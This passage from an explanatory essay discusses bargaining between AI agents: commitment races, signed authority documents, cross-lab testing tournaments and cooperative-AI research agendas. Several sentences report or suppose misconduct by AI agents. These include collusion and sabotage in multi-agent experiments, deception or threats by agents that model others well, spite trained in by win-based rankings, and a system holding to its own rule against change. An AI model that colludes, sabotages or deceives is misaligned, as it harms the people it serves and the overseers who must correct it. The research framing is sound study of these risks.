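Fallbacks for clashing commitments need careful design, because making a clash less harmful can encourage agents to commit. In the earlier commitment race, each side loses 0.1 in a clash, and a quarter of negotiations end in one, so the average combined loss is 0.05. Suppose a fallback reduces each side's loss in a clash to 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 an agent loses by giving in. Each side then does better by committing, whatever the other side does, so every negotiation ends in a clash and the average combined loss rises to 0.08. In this example, a fallback reduces the combined loss only if it brings each side's loss in a clash below 0.025. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to be fallbacks without this drawback.

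### Better tools for disclosure and commitment

Conditional disclosure would help agents that are reluctant to reveal information. A much simpler tool is a digitally signed document, which Anthropic has considered giving to agents, according to NDTV Profit. It would verify the user's instructions and objectives, and the rules the agent must follow. Other agents could then check that the agent has permission to make a deal.

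But B's owner could use the same document to prove that B isn't allowed to accept fewer than eight hours, so each owner would have a reason to sign first.

More reliable commitments can also make impasse more common, as in the earlier example where A and B can each try to commit to demanding eight hours. If every attempt succeeds, each agent tries a third of the time and one negotiation in nine fails, which is still more than the one in 16 that fails when only a quarter of attempts succeed.

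A tool that lets agents make promises conditional on each other's promises would be more useful than one that only makes ultimatums believable. It could, for example, use a signed document to prove that an agent has authority to sign agreements and must keep them, without stating the agent's price limit. The agent's owner could still publish the limit in some other way.

### Testing systems with unfamiliar partners

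Tests between copies of one system can't reveal that it is incompatible with others. Torges proposes tournaments in which different laboratories' systems interact during training or before deployment. With one system from each of five laboratories, there would be ten pairings of different systems and five pairings of copies. If every system does well with its copy and badly with other systems, the likely cause is a difference in norms rather than a lack of skill. Testers could check this by giving both sides the same instructions about fairness and seeing whether different systems then do as well together as copies do.

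Larger groups of agents need testing too. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into bad results for everyone. All of those agents came from one company, so groups of agents from different companies might fail in other ways.

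A tournament can also create the spiteful preferences it is supposed to detect. If the organisers rank systems by how often they beat their opponents, developers will train them to win, and spite will become useful again. Ranking each system by its average gain across all partners would avoid this. The organisers could also publish each pair's combined gain.

A stricter version would require every new system to pass a test with existing ones in a sealed environment. Later developers would have to adapt to the first, which solves the coordination problem but lets the first developer choose the norm. Torges warns that this could encourage companies to race to deploy. A neutral body could reduce the first developer's advantage by testing every system against its own reference agents, although the companies would then argue over how those agents should bargain.

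### The research agendas

Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focuses on catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. Its priorities include credible commitments, bargaining methods that avoid destructive conflict, and ways to train systems that learn alongside each other. It also covers how people behave when they supervise AI systems or delegate decisions to them.

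*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, covers cooperation between people and machines as well as between AI systems. It divides the research into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Dafoe and colleagues also point out that an agent that understands others well can deceive or threaten them more effectively, and that agents that cooperate well can collude against everyone else. The risk of collusion is a reason not to treat a high rate of agreement between AI systems as a success in itself.

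More recent agendas focus more on markets with many agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge spontaneously, closely connected to the human one. They consider ways to design it deliberately, including auctions that allocate resources fairly.

For example, A and B could each receive 60 tokens to spend on hours, with the price adjusting until all 12 are sold. The price settles at ten tokens and each agent gets six hours, the same as under Nash's rule, without either having to make a demand. If A had 120 tokens, the price would be 15 and A would get eight hours, so the dispute shifts to how many tokens each agent should receive. If owners can buy tokens with ordinary money, richer owners will get more machine time, and Tomašev and colleagues list greater inequality among the dangers of a closely connected economy.

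Researchers are also studying how people cooperate. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) draws on moral psychology and cultural evolution. It cites a test in which leading AI models changed a moral judgement in up to 22% of cases when they received the same considerations in a different order. Other agents would struggle to rely on such an agent to follow a shared norm, because its view of a fair division could depend on who spoke first.

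### Could developers leave this to the AI systems?

Torges argues that bargaining needs to be studied separately even if AI systems do what their overseers want and the overseers don't want a ruinous conflict. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Torges's example, both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Two AI systems could likewise be perfectly loyal to different overseers and still disagree about which peaceful settlement to accept.

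More capable systems might reason their way to a shared rule for which deals are acceptable. But by the time they are capable enough, training or an early commitment may have fixed each system's own rule, and a system that is certain its rule is right has no reason to replace it. Its overseers could step in if they notice the problem in time and can still change the system.

This objection has some force for everyday commerce. Failed deals there are frequent and do little harm, so developers can see what went wrong and correct it in the next release. The objection is much weaker for a confrontation that allows no second attempt, since an incompatibility might stay hidden until it does serious damage.

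Acting early also carries a risk, because the ignorance that helps developers agree makes it easier for them to agree on a bad norm. They could reduce this risk by first settling how their systems should handle a clash and leaving the rule for dividing things open to revision.
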